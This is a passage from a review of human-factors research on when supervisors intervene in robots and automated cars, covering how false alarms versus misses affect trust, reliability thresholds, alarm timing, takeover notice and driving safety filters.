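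Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both other groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or going back over ground it had already covered, while experienced operators gave it more time to free itself. Even so, one experienced operator thought they had been impatient in one tunnel, because the robot seemed about to correct itself.

This difference is probably less certain than the analysis suggests. The degrees of freedom imply that the analysis treated the 108 interventions as if they came from 108 people, but each person made four. Someone who is hasty in one tunnel will probably be hasty in the next, so their four interventions aren't four independent pieces of evidence.

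The robot explored significantly more ground after help from intermediate or experienced operators than after help from novices. Novices' help did not significantly increase how much it explored compared with working alone. In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with people's help. Late in the mission there, it mistakenly chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants noticed.

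It is hard to tell how much of the novices' poor results came from stepping in early, because they also chose worse waypoints. In the first tunnel, both novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage. The rules also made stepping in early more harmful than it would be in a real mission, because anyone who used their only waypoint on a brief delay could not step in again when the planned failure came. The comparison with the robot alone is also weak, since the degrees of freedom suggest that it included only four unaided runs, one for each tunnel. The researchers could separate timing from skill by simulating an expert's waypoint at the moment a novice stepped in, and a novice's waypoint at the moment an expert did.

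Novices did not seem to know that their help was less useful. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help so that they didn't have to decide when to step in. Jiang and colleagues describe this preference as especially strong among novices, but the differences between the groups were not significant. Of the 27 participants, 25 said they would help if asked, and the other two had no preference.

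Some of the same researchers then trained a robot to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be useful (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*). Twenty people supervised a real four-legged robot while also checking pictures of objects it had found. They reported the highest workload when the robot never asked and they had to notice trouble themselves (52 out of 100, compared with 39 for the trained robot). The trained robot also explored 19% more ground than the one that never asked. Trust ratings did not differ significantly, so being asked may have made supervision easier without making people trust the robot more.

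### Making the robot match expectations

Supervisors have less reason to step in when a robot behaves as they expect. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried this with 43 drivers in a simulator. The car controlled its own speed, and drivers could override it with the pedals or change its target speed. After each drive, the adaptive version reset its planned speed wherever the driver had used the pedals, to halfway between its own speed and the driver's. It also began each speed change up to three seconds earlier than the driver had, because people usually react late.

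Drivers intervened 55% of the time in the ordinary car and 23% of the time in the adaptive one. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers counted interventions. If a driver raised the target speed in the ordinary car, all the time at the higher speed counted as an intervention on every drive. The adaptive car saved the new speed, so driving at that speed no longer counted on the next drive. Pedal use, which this counting method doesn't affect, fell from 22% of the time to 12%. Everyone drove the ordinary car first, so practice may also have contributed to the drop.

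Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5 with the adaptive car, but six drivers preferred the ordinary version. Several drivers liked the adaptive car's speeds better but still rated it lower overall because its behavior was not explained. For example, it might drive faster than the target speed on the display because it had learned to do so from the driver on an earlier drive, and some drivers no longer understood why.

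A designer can also change how the robot looks as it approaches. From their data on stopping distances, Gao and colleagues calculated that about 36% of people would stop the humanoid before it came within 1.10 metres with its arms outstretched. If it lowered its arms on the way, the figure would be about 8%. They did not test this change on people. They treat these comfort distances separately from the limits needed to prevent injury, because a person may feel comfortable with a robot that is too close to stop in time.

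Matching a supervisor's expectations has drawbacks when those expectations are wrong. A robot that learns from every correction will also copy the poor ones, which were common in *Q-OIL*. Drivers in the study by Schwager and colleagues were irritated at having to undo changes the car had learned from accidental inputs. The supervisor also never learns what the robot could have done, so they may be just as wrong about the next robot.

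### Showing what the robot has detected

In the obstacle game, players were mainly unsure whether the robot had seen the obstacle. A coloured ring around each detected obstacle would remove that uncertainty. Players could then ignore the ringed obstacles, and the robots could keep taking the shortest safe route. McPherson and colleagues did not test such a display. On a real robot, it would help only when the detections were correct, and a supervisor with many robots would have to find time to look at it.

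*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tested several ways of giving people feedback on a robot that shared control with them. Simple visual feedback significantly raised average trust in a sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52. In a shelving task, average trust rose from 4.40 to 5.28, but this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two increases are almost the same size, so the difference in significance is weak evidence that the display works for sorting but not for shelving. More detailed visual feedback and both kinds of spoken feedback produced no significant gain in either task, so adding information doesn't necessarily raise trust.

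A display that explains the robot's actions can't prevent every needless intervention. The explanation may reassure a supervisor who fears a collision, but a driver who dislikes the car's speed in a bend will still dislike the speed after reading it.

### Training the supervisor

Experienced operators in the tunnel experiment waited longer and helped the robot more, but this does not show that training would have the same effect. The five experienced operators may have differed from the novices in other ways, and Jiang and colleagues did not train anyone. They suggest that robots should instead estimate each operator's expertise and adapt, for example by giving novices more guidance and interrupting experts less.

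Experienced users sometimes intervene more often than new ones. Anthropic's report *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users more often approved each action in advance. Experienced users let the agent start work and stepped in when they wanted to redirect it, so their higher interruption rate did not mean they supervised it more closely overall.

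Training can be more selective than letting people watch a robot for hours. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed people only the moments when the choice of action mattered most. A moment counted as critical if the expected result of the best action was much better than the average result of all possible actions. On an empty motorway, a slight change of course hardly matters, but when the car in front brakes hard, most actions lead to a crash.

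In the main experiment, 60 people learned about two simulated self-driving cars. One had trained for longer, although the two crashed at fairly similar rates. Some participants saw ten critical moments for each car, others saw random moments, and a third group watched a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in new situations. Those who had seen the critical moments were significantly more willing to take over from the worse car than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other groups made no significant distinction between the cars.

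People who had seen the critical moments were also less willing to take over in general, even from the worse car, which could not handle two of the seven critical situations in the test. The same training could therefore reduce unnecessary takeovers but also make people miss necessary ones. Some unnecessary takeovers may also remain, since in an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, almost half of those who had seen a program act correctly in critical moments said they would still take control in similar ones. Participants in both experiments judged still pictures, with no consequences if they were wrong.

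Supervisors can also learn by watching a robot when they are not allowed to help. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran 12 search missions with two expert operators, who were allowed to direct the robots in only six. The teams found 90 of 96 hidden objects with the operators' direction and 81 without it, but the results were similar in routine conditions. Each operator had already taken part in about 100 missions, yet after watching the robots work alone, both said they trusted the robots more and thought them more competent. Staff with emergency stop buttons followed the robots, so the operators could see how they coped without risking serious damage. Novices could practise under the same arrangement and see the robot recover from delays that they would normally have cut short.

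## Do false alarms damage trust more than misses?

Designers of warning systems usually have to accept more false alarms to get fewer misses, because an alarm sensitive enough to catch almost every danger will also react to harmless events. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) explain in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that most safety-critical industries set their alarms to miss as little as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false. If false alarms damage trust more than misses, this policy may make the alarms less effective.

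### Separate errors, separate effects?

If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, the household has reason to doubt it when it sounds, but no reason to check for smoke when it is silent. If the alarm instead sounds only when there is a fire but misses half of all fires, people should leave at once when they hear it and still check for fire when they don't.

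The classic hypothesis, based on Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, is that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct, and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences during which nothing is wrong.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested the hypothesis in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems with help from an alarm. When the alarm was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively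 independent.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of this work with 39 student pilots and an eye tracker. Ten system failures occurred during the flights. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

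| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Ground targets found, when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures watched the gauges more than those with no alarm, but looked immediately when it sounded. Pilots who had more false alarms were slow to look, and when busy they detected less than half as many failures as pilots with no alarm. The differences in finding ground targets could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

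Most of these results fit the hypothesis, but the time pilots spent watching the gauges doesn't quite fit. Pilots whose alarm mostly gave false alarms watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect alarm, even though their alarm missed only one failure. That miss may have justified some of the extra watching, but Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms had also made the pilots distrust the alarm in general.

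### False alarms can reduce reliance too

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, suspected that the drone experiments had been too insensitive to detect this effect. They gave 32 students a simpler pair of tasks. Each student used a joystick to follow a drifting target while checking whether a gauge, made deliberately hard to read, was within a permitted range. For three of the four groups, a recorded voice gave an alert when an automated aid detected a failure.

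The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 scored trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. Both faulty aids were right on 60% of trials, and students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Ability to detect failures | Response time to failures with a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 s (no alert) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
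| False alarms only | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| Misses only | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

(The ability to detect failures is z(H) − z(F), the signal detection measure from the section on measuring trust.)

As the hypothesis predicts, misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed failures responded to correct alerts as fast as those with a perfect aid. False alarms slowed students down and made them worse at detecting failures. Detection ability differed by about 1.6 standard deviations between the two faulty aids, a very large gap. But the analysis included only seven or eight students per group, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.8 standard deviations.

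Dixon and colleagues found a surprising effect on the joystick task, where they measured tracking error early in each trial, before any failure or alert. One aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. Yet their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and between 98 and 131 for those with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two faulty aids was not significant. But on trials with no failure and no alert, tracking was about 1.9 standard deviations worse with the false-alarm aid than with the perfect one. False alarms had therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance.

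Students using this aid may sensibly have looked at the permitted range in advance because they expected to have to check the gauge soon. The voice spoke in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and was wrong 44% of the time. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it because these students responded more slowly, not faster. But they might have been even slower if they hadn't looked in advance.

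Another possibility is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and come to regard the whole aid as faulty. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* by making both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

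Varying the accuracy of the green cues between 75% and 95% did not significantly change students' compliance with the red ones. But among students whose green cues were 90% accurate, those whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on the green cues, while those whose red cues were right only 75% of the time did not rely on them at all. The two groups' reliance differed by more than one standard deviation (p = 0.004).

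Since everyone received the same feedback, false alarms can't have had this effect just because they were easier to see. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat than of reporting one that isn't there, and so stop accepting the all-clear as soon as they have any reason to doubt the aid. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, whereas compliance fell only after a larger drop in positive predictive value. Reliance may be more easily lost than compliance, whichever type of error causes the doubt.

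### In a simulated car, misses cost more trust

Both Dixon and colleagues and Wiczorek and colleagues inferred trust from people's behavior and reported no trust ratings. In *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust* (2020), Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues asked people to rate their trust and found that misses damaged it more than false alarms did.

The 80 participants sat in a simulated self-driving car while they did a visual search task on another screen. The car warned them about stopped vehicles ahead, and its emergency brakes came on if they failed to take over in time. Each person made one trip on a straight road and one on a curvy road, with 12 events per trip. The car made no errors for one group, while the other groups experienced four false alarms, four misses, or two of each.

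People who had experienced false alarms had significantly higher trust after the trip than those who had experienced misses (p < 0.001). Error type (false alarm, miss or none) accounted for about 31% of the variation in final trust. These results are somewhat less certain than they look, because the degrees of freedom show that the main analysis treated 160 trips by 80 people as if a different person had made each one.

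Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also conclude that risky roads strengthened the effects of the errors. In the plan for the experiment, *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (2019), Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues had predicted the opposite, since drivers might expect the car to cope with a straight road and forgive its errors on a difficult one. The published results don't settle which is right. People felt more at risk on the curvy road, and those who felt more at risk trusted the car less, but the paper doesn't report a test of whether a miss reduced trust more on a curvy road than on a straight one.

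Under that plan, participants earned 1 point for each letter they found in the search task and lost 5 each time the emergency brakes came on. Points counted towards a cash bonus of up to $35. A false alarm therefore took away a few seconds of searching, while a miss could lose them 5 points and subject them to the shock of sudden braking. In the joystick experiment, a missed failure had no such penalty, and students had at least 18 seconds to notice it themselves.

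The difference between ratings and behaviour can't explain everything. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Chancey and colleagues also measured trust and found that false alarms reduced it more than misses did.

### When people can't tell that the machine is wrong

Some experiments find no difference in trust. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. An automated aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Everyone used the aid at two settings, with 100 images at each setting, and half of the images contained a mine.

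| Setting | Mines found | Mines missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 of 50 | 11 | 6 | 87% | 83% |
| More false alarms | 45 of 50 | 5 | 12 | 79% | 83% |

Trust did not differ significantly between the settings. The comparison between the two errors is fair because the second setting replaced six misses with six false alarms and left total accuracy unchanged. But the participants were novices and received no feedback while using the aid. If the aid boxed a rock, many of them would have had no way to know that it was not a mine, and errors they didn't recognise can't have affected their trust much.

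A similar experiment in 2023 gave 50 people advice from both an automated aid and a human partner, again without feedback. The aid's errors were mostly false alarms for one group and mostly misses for the other, but trust in the aid did not differ significantly between the groups. The group with fewer false alarms trusted the human partner more, possibly because the partner sometimes pointed out mines the aid had missed.

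Expertise could change these results. A trained sonar operator would recognise more of the aid's mistakes than a student, and so might react to them more strongly.

### Do air traffic controllers ignore false alerts?

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after hearing many false ones. The student pilots' slow glances and missed failures are an example. Air traffic controllers have a similar warning system, which alerts them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close.

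Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no sign of a cry wolf effect in radar records around 497 real-world alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often.

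Comparing five facilities is a weak test, because they may also differ in traffic, staffing and training. If the comparison used one average per facility, only a correlation above about 0.88 would have been significant. The radar records also can't show whether controllers trusted the alerts.

Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came, so they had already seen the problem on their own screens. That is a better reason to think that false alerts did little harm here. Someone who can check an alert at a glance doesn't have to choose between obeying it and ignoring it. The student pilots had to interrupt a demanding search to check an alert, and they responded much more slowly only when they were busy.

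### Why the answers differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison between them can show which difference matters most. The harm each kind of error does is a likely candidate, because the results from the simulated car are hard to explain without it. For a driver, a missed warning before a stopped lorry is more dangerous than a false alarm on an empty road. In a factory where every false alarm stops the production line and a missed fault spoils one cheap part, false alarms could easily damage trust more than misses.

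How noticeable an error is also affects trust. A false alarm usually draws attention, while a miss may go unnoticed unless something goes wrong, as it did when the car's emergency brakes came on. However, false alarms still affected reliance when feedback was equal.

False alarms can do more total damage to trust than misses even if each one does less. The laboratory experiments gave people similar numbers of both, but real dangers are usually rare outside the laboratory, so false alarms tend to outnumber misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 robot actions, the overseer made 49 false alarms and only 2 misses. If every miss took away 10 points of trust and every false alarm took away 1, the false alarms would take away 49 points in total and the misses 20. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues could therefore be right that a miss is worse than a false alarm, even if false alarms are the bigger problem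 for users overall.

The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Someone may still rate an alarm as trustworthy because it never misses anything, but respond slowly because 44% of its alerts are false and it makes sense to check each one. The slower responses show reduced compliance, but not necessarily lower overall trust.

### Alarms that make sense

The calculations so far treat all false alarms as equal. Lees and Lee tested this by comparing random alarms with unnecessary but understandable ones.

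Sixty-four people drove through a simulated town, where each met 17 events. Five required the driver to act, and the other 12 were routine, such as a vehicle parking. One group heard an alarm before every event. Another heard alarms for the five events that required action and 12 more at random. In both groups, only 5 of the 17 alarms were necessary, a positive predictive value of 29%. A third group heard only the five necessary alarms, and a fourth heard none. Half of each group also did a distracting task on a touchscreen.

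Random alarms reduced trust and compliance, but unnecessary alarms made drivers more willing to trust and respond to later warnings. Positive predictive value alone therefore can't predict how people will react to an alarm.

Lees and Lee explain the result by distinguishing, as Lee and See do, between trust in what a machine does and trust in how it works. Both kinds of alarm are useless as warnings, so both should reduce trust in what the machine does. But a driver who hears an alarm and then sees a vehicle parking learns something about how the system works, because its sensors are evidently detecting other vehicles and would probably detect one that braked suddenly.

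The timing of the alarms may have helped, because they came two seconds before each event and an unnecessary alarm could look like a successful prediction. The system's stated purpose probably mattered too, since it was supposed to warn of potential threats and a vehicle parking ahead arguably is one. If its makers had promised warnings only of imminent collisions, the same alarm would have looked like a mistake.

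Drivers in this experiment also heard far more alarms than they would on a real road. Lees and Lee cite a field test in which a collision warning sounded about once every 100 miles. Even an understandable alarm may become annoying after months of driving, which a short simulator session can't show. A conflict alert about two aircraft on converging paths makes sense to a controller even if the aircraft would have passed safely, which may be another reason controllers kept responding.

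### Telling people how often the alarm is wrong

If an unexplained false alarm does more harm than one that makes sense, a designer could try explaining the errors in advance. Before each setting in the sonar experiment, Knocton and colleagues told half of the participants how often to expect false alarms, and that the setting also affected how many mines the aid would detect.

The informed group trusted the aid more, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.04), and judged the images more consistently. When the aid gave more false alarms, people who did not know about the settings became more willing to report a mine, although mines were no more common. Informed participants did not change significantly. But they were not significantly better than the uninformed group at telling mines from other objects, and were no more confident in their own ability.

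Higher trust isn't necessarily better calibrated. The information made participants think better of an aid that was not helping them. Once they had practised, they were right about 84% of the time on their own, almost exactly as often as the aid. With the aid, they were right 81% of the time at one setting and 82% at the other.

The information was also misleading. The researchers told participants to expect a false alarm on 12% or 24% of trials, but those rates applied only to images without a mine. The true rates across all trials were 6% and 12%. So trust rose even though the aid was made to sound twice as prone to false alarms as it was. Perhaps people valued being prepared for the errors, or took the researchers' openness as a sign that the aid was well designed.

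Knocton and colleagues suggest giving people the positive predictive value in future. This is the probability that a box on the screen contains a mine, which is what an operator has to judge. In this experiment it was 87% or 79%, and neither figure is easy to guess from a false alarm rate of 12% or 24%.

### Is there a threshold at 70%?

Researchers often say that an automated aid is worth using only if it is right at least 70% of the time. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's review of earlier experiments, which estimated the reliability below which people do worse with an aid than without one. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the threshold as 70% to 75%.

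Aids that were 60% reliable made people perform worse in some of the experiments above. Students with many false alarms detected failures less well than students with no aid, and busy pilots did worse with either kind of faulty alarm. When the pilots were not busy, they detected every failure with or without an alarm, but the same alarms cut their response time from about 7 seconds to about 3. In the joystick experiment, students whose aid missed most failures detected failures about as well and as quickly as students with no aid, although their tracking was worse. Whether a 60% reliable aid is useful therefore depends on the kind of error it makes and on what else the person has to do.

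The answer also depends on how well people do the task alone. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones, in a task designed so that they would be right about 80% of the time without help. Half of the students worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the others with one that was right 70% of the time. Students used the better aid too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right raised their trust in the aid, their use of it and their performance. Students with the worse aid followed it to some extent, even with feedback.

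Wiczorek and Meyer regard any use of the worse aid as a mistake. A calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that a person is right 80% of the time alone, that faulty and sound products are equally common, and that the aid's errors have nothing to do with the person's. The person treats the aid's advice as one more piece of evidence, and demands less proof for a decision that agrees with it. If they give the advice exactly the right weight, they can reach these levels of accuracy:

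| Accuracy of the aid | Best accuracy of person and aid together |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 81% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 92% |

An aid's benefit grows smoothly from zero as its accuracy improves, with no threshold at 70%, and even an aid that is less accurate than the person can help a little. An aid does harm when people give it too much weight. For example, someone who is 80% accurate alone would fall to 70% if they always obeyed the 70% aid. An aid also does harm when attending to it takes time people need for something else.

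Recent experiments don't test the threshold precisely. Zhang and colleagues compared aids that were right 82% and 50% of the time in a task where students classified shapes. Students responded significantly more slowly with the 50% aid than alone. The 82% aid helped with difficult shapes but did not make students process them more efficiently. The threshold, if there is one, could lie anywhere between 50% and 82%.

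Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 people an aid that was right on 80 of 100 trials, well above the threshold. Participants steered with a joystick and could switch to another display to check for threats. When the aid reported a threat, it was right 70% of the time. In the first quarter of the session, 4 people followed nearly all of its alarms without checking, and 19 hardly ever did. By the last quarter, the numbers were 16 and 15, so people had settled on almost opposite strategies for the same alarm. Schuler and Yang describe the second group as having discarded the aid, but some of them may have checked each alarm and then acted on it.

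More reliable warnings can make people less careful. In *Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, 43 people drove a simulator while doing another task. They responded to alarms from the less reliable system by leaving more space behind the car in front. With more reliable systems, they came to depend on the warnings and drove closer.

The 70% rule is also ambiguous, because "reliability" usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. The overseer in the example of 1,000 actions made 949 correct decisions, so it was 95% reliable, although only 27% of its interventions were needed. An alarm that never sounded would have been 98% reliable despite missing every failure. When dangers are rare, almost any alarm reaches 70% overall accuracy, but very few would meet a rule that 70% of warnings must be correct.

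## Does it matter when and how strongly a machine steps in?

A collision alarm can be right about the danger but sound after the driver has already braked. Researchers who count it only as a correct warning will miss how its lateness affects trust. Trust may also depend on how much a machine does when it steps in, from slightly correcting the steering to completing a whole task without permission.

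### Early and late collision alarms

In *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour*, Abe and Richardson compared early, middle and late alarms in a driving simulator. Drivers responded sooner to an imminent collision when the alarm was early, and they trusted late alarms less than early or middle ones.

Two later experiments suggest that drivers trust early alarms more mainly for reasons other than better braking. *The influence of alarm timing on braking response and driver trust* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) found that, at 30 mph, drivers trusted early alarms more even when the car in front slowed so gently that an early alarm was unlikely to improve their braking. *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) found that, at 40, 60 and 70 mph, an alarm's promptness influenced trust ratings more than the improvement in braking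 did.

Drivers typically expected the alarm before they began to brake, and their trust fell substantially when it came afterwards. Abe (2005), in *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems*, likewise attributes the loss of trust to a mismatch between expected and actual timing.

When the car in front brakes and an attentive driver brakes 1.2 seconds later, an alarm at 1.5 seconds does nothing for that driver, though it might still save someone who was looking at a phone. The alarm is technically a false positive, because the drive would have gone well without it. To the driver it feels more like a miss, because they had to spot the danger alone. They may also conclude that the alarm would come too late if they were distracted, even though it might come in time.

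An early alarm can also seem false because most threatening situations resolve on their own. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm sounds whenever a car is 4 seconds from hitting the one in front, and that 5 in every 100 such situations become emergencies. If only 20 of the 100 reach 2 seconds, including all 5 emergencies, an alarm set to 2 seconds would have a positive predictive value of 25% instead of 5%. A driver who brakes as soon as an early alarm sounds also never finds out whether the danger was real.

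*Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system* (Jamson, Lai and Carsten, 2008) cites previous work in which the earlier a warning came, the more likely drivers were to think it was a false alarm. This seems to contradict the finding that drivers trust early alarms most. But the 30 mph experiment tested imminent collisions, so drivers soon saw that the alarm was right. On an ordinary road, many early alarms would not be followed by an imminent collision.

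Trust in early alarms helps drivers only when the system works. In *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2006) exposed drivers to a false alarm and a missing alarm. Drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to the false alarm, and they reacted late when no alarm came in a critical situation. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to the false alarm, and the missing alarm did not affect them. Early alarms had therefore increased both compliance and reliance.

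### Fitting the alarm to the driver

If drivers judge an alarm against their own reactions, the same timing can't suit everyone. Jamson, Lai and Carsten tested an alarm that adapted to each driver's reaction time. It sounded when the distance to the car in front fell below:

warning distance = v × T + v²/(2a) − u²/(2a)

v is the speed of the driver's car, u is the speed of the car in front, T is the driver's assumed reaction time, and a is the assumed braking rate of both cars, 5 metres per second squared. When the two cars travel at the same speed, the last two terms cancel out, and the alarm sounds whenever the driver is less than T seconds behind. The ordinary version set T to 1.5 seconds for every driver, which is about 34 metres at 50 mph. Someone who likes to follow 1.2 seconds behind would therefore set off the alarm when nothing had gone wrong.

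Forty-five drivers tried both versions of the alarm in a simulator, and both made driving safer. Aggressive drivers, who followed closely and sought thrills, rated both alarms worse than other drivers did, but they found the adaptive one less irritating and stressful than the other. The other drivers had no preference. These ratings concern acceptance more than trust, but acceptance matters too. In a field test that Jamson and colleagues cite, drivers recognised the safety benefits of a collision alarm, yet a third would have switched it off if they could.

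The adaptive alarm may have been less irritating only because it sounded later. The researchers measured reaction time from when a driver released the accelerator to when they pressed the brake, which leaves out the time spent noticing the danger. Most of these times were probably well below 1.5 seconds. A later alarm for everyone might have pleased the aggressive drivers just as much.

### Mistimed beeps and false ones

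Designers may have to choose between warning early, with more false alarms, and waiting until the danger is clear. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, tested how well people cope with each kind of error. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam videos, each containing a hazard, and pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. Beeps came 0.5 or 0.25 seconds before the hazard appeared, at the same moment, or 0.1 seconds after. Some trials had no beep.

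Beeps at all four times made people faster. The earliest cut response times by about 0.4 seconds compared with no beep, and reduced accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Even the latest beep, a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared, helped. People without a beep took about half a second to respond, so this beep still usually came before they would have reacted. The result therefore need not conflict with the distrust of late collision alarms.

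In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, half of the videos contained no hazard. For one group, 20 of the 100 beeps were false alarms, and for the other, half were. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with a correct beep than without beeps.

Song and Wolfe conclude that people tolerate poor timing better than false alarms. That is plausible, but the task also changed between the experiments. In the first, a hazard was certain to come, so a beep could simply prompt people to answer. In the second, people had to decide whether there was a hazard at all, and in comparable trials they took about 1.7 seconds to answer instead of 0.3. The experiments measured speed and accuracy, so they show that people didn't benefit from the beeps, but not how much people trusted them.

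### How much notice does a driver need?

A conditionally automated car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then asks the person to take over. The person may be watching a film, so they need much more notice than an attentive driver needs from a collision alarm. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They define takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

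An earlier review found that drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A few people take far longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time would leave them in danger. Researchers have recommended between 5 and 15 seconds of notice, depending on the driver and the situation. On average, these recommendations allow about 6 seconds more than the takeover time.

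Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve with more notice up to a point, then get worse. The evidence is stronger for the improvement than for the decline. In 8 of the 11 studies they list as examples, the researchers recommended the longest notice they tested or longer. Those studies suggest that more notice helped within the range tested, but they can't show where it stops helping. In 2024, for instance, Wu and colleagues tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h and recommended 15. Drivers given 15 seconds took over after 3.1 seconds on average, which left almost 12 seconds to settle into driving. Wan and Wu tested up to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable, partly because they also wanted takeovers to be efficient. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

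Too much notice could still reduce trust. At 60 km/h, a request 15 seconds in advance comes 250 metres before the problem, where the driver may see only clear road. Liang and colleagues argue that either too little or too much notice can reduce trust, and cite Huang and Pitts's warning that drivers may mistake such an early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. Their argument fits the experiments on collision alarms, but studies that evaluate notice by driving performance, efficiency or preference provide only indirect evidence about trust.

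A quick takeover also doesn't prove that the driver was ready. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, gives the example of a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead as it approaches roadworks. The driver glances up and says they are ready, but they may have understood the situation or may just be complying with the request. Trust is also different from readiness, since a driver can trust the car completely and be unable to take control, or distrust it and still be able to drive.

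### Small corrections and sudden ones

Some machines change what the driver does instead of giving a warning. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two safety filters in a racing simulator. A safety filter checks the driver's steering, accelerator and brake inputs, and changes them if they would put the car at risk of leaving the track or hitting another car.

The comparison filter, called a last-resort filter, leaves the driver alone until the car is about to leave its safe set, meaning the situations from which it can still avoid an accident. It then replaces the driver's inputs completely. The human-centred filter steps in slightly earlier and looks for the smallest change that satisfies this rule:

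Q ≥ 0.7 × V

V is roughly the closest the car would come to the track edge or another car if it drove as safely as possible from now on. Q is the same distance if the car first carries out the chosen input and then drives as safely as possible. Suppose V is 2 metres, and Q is 0.9 metres for keeping the accelerator down. The human-centred filter eases off the accelerator or adjusts the steering just enough to keep the distance at 1.4 metres. The last-resort filter does nothing yet, because V is still above zero.

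The check runs 30 times a second and each time allows the distance to shrink by up to 30%. The distance could therefore fall from 2 metres to about 6 centimetres in a third of a second, so the human-centred filter isn't especially cautious. The filter chose from 2,000 possible inputs, ranging from the driver's own to those of the safest policy the researchers had trained.

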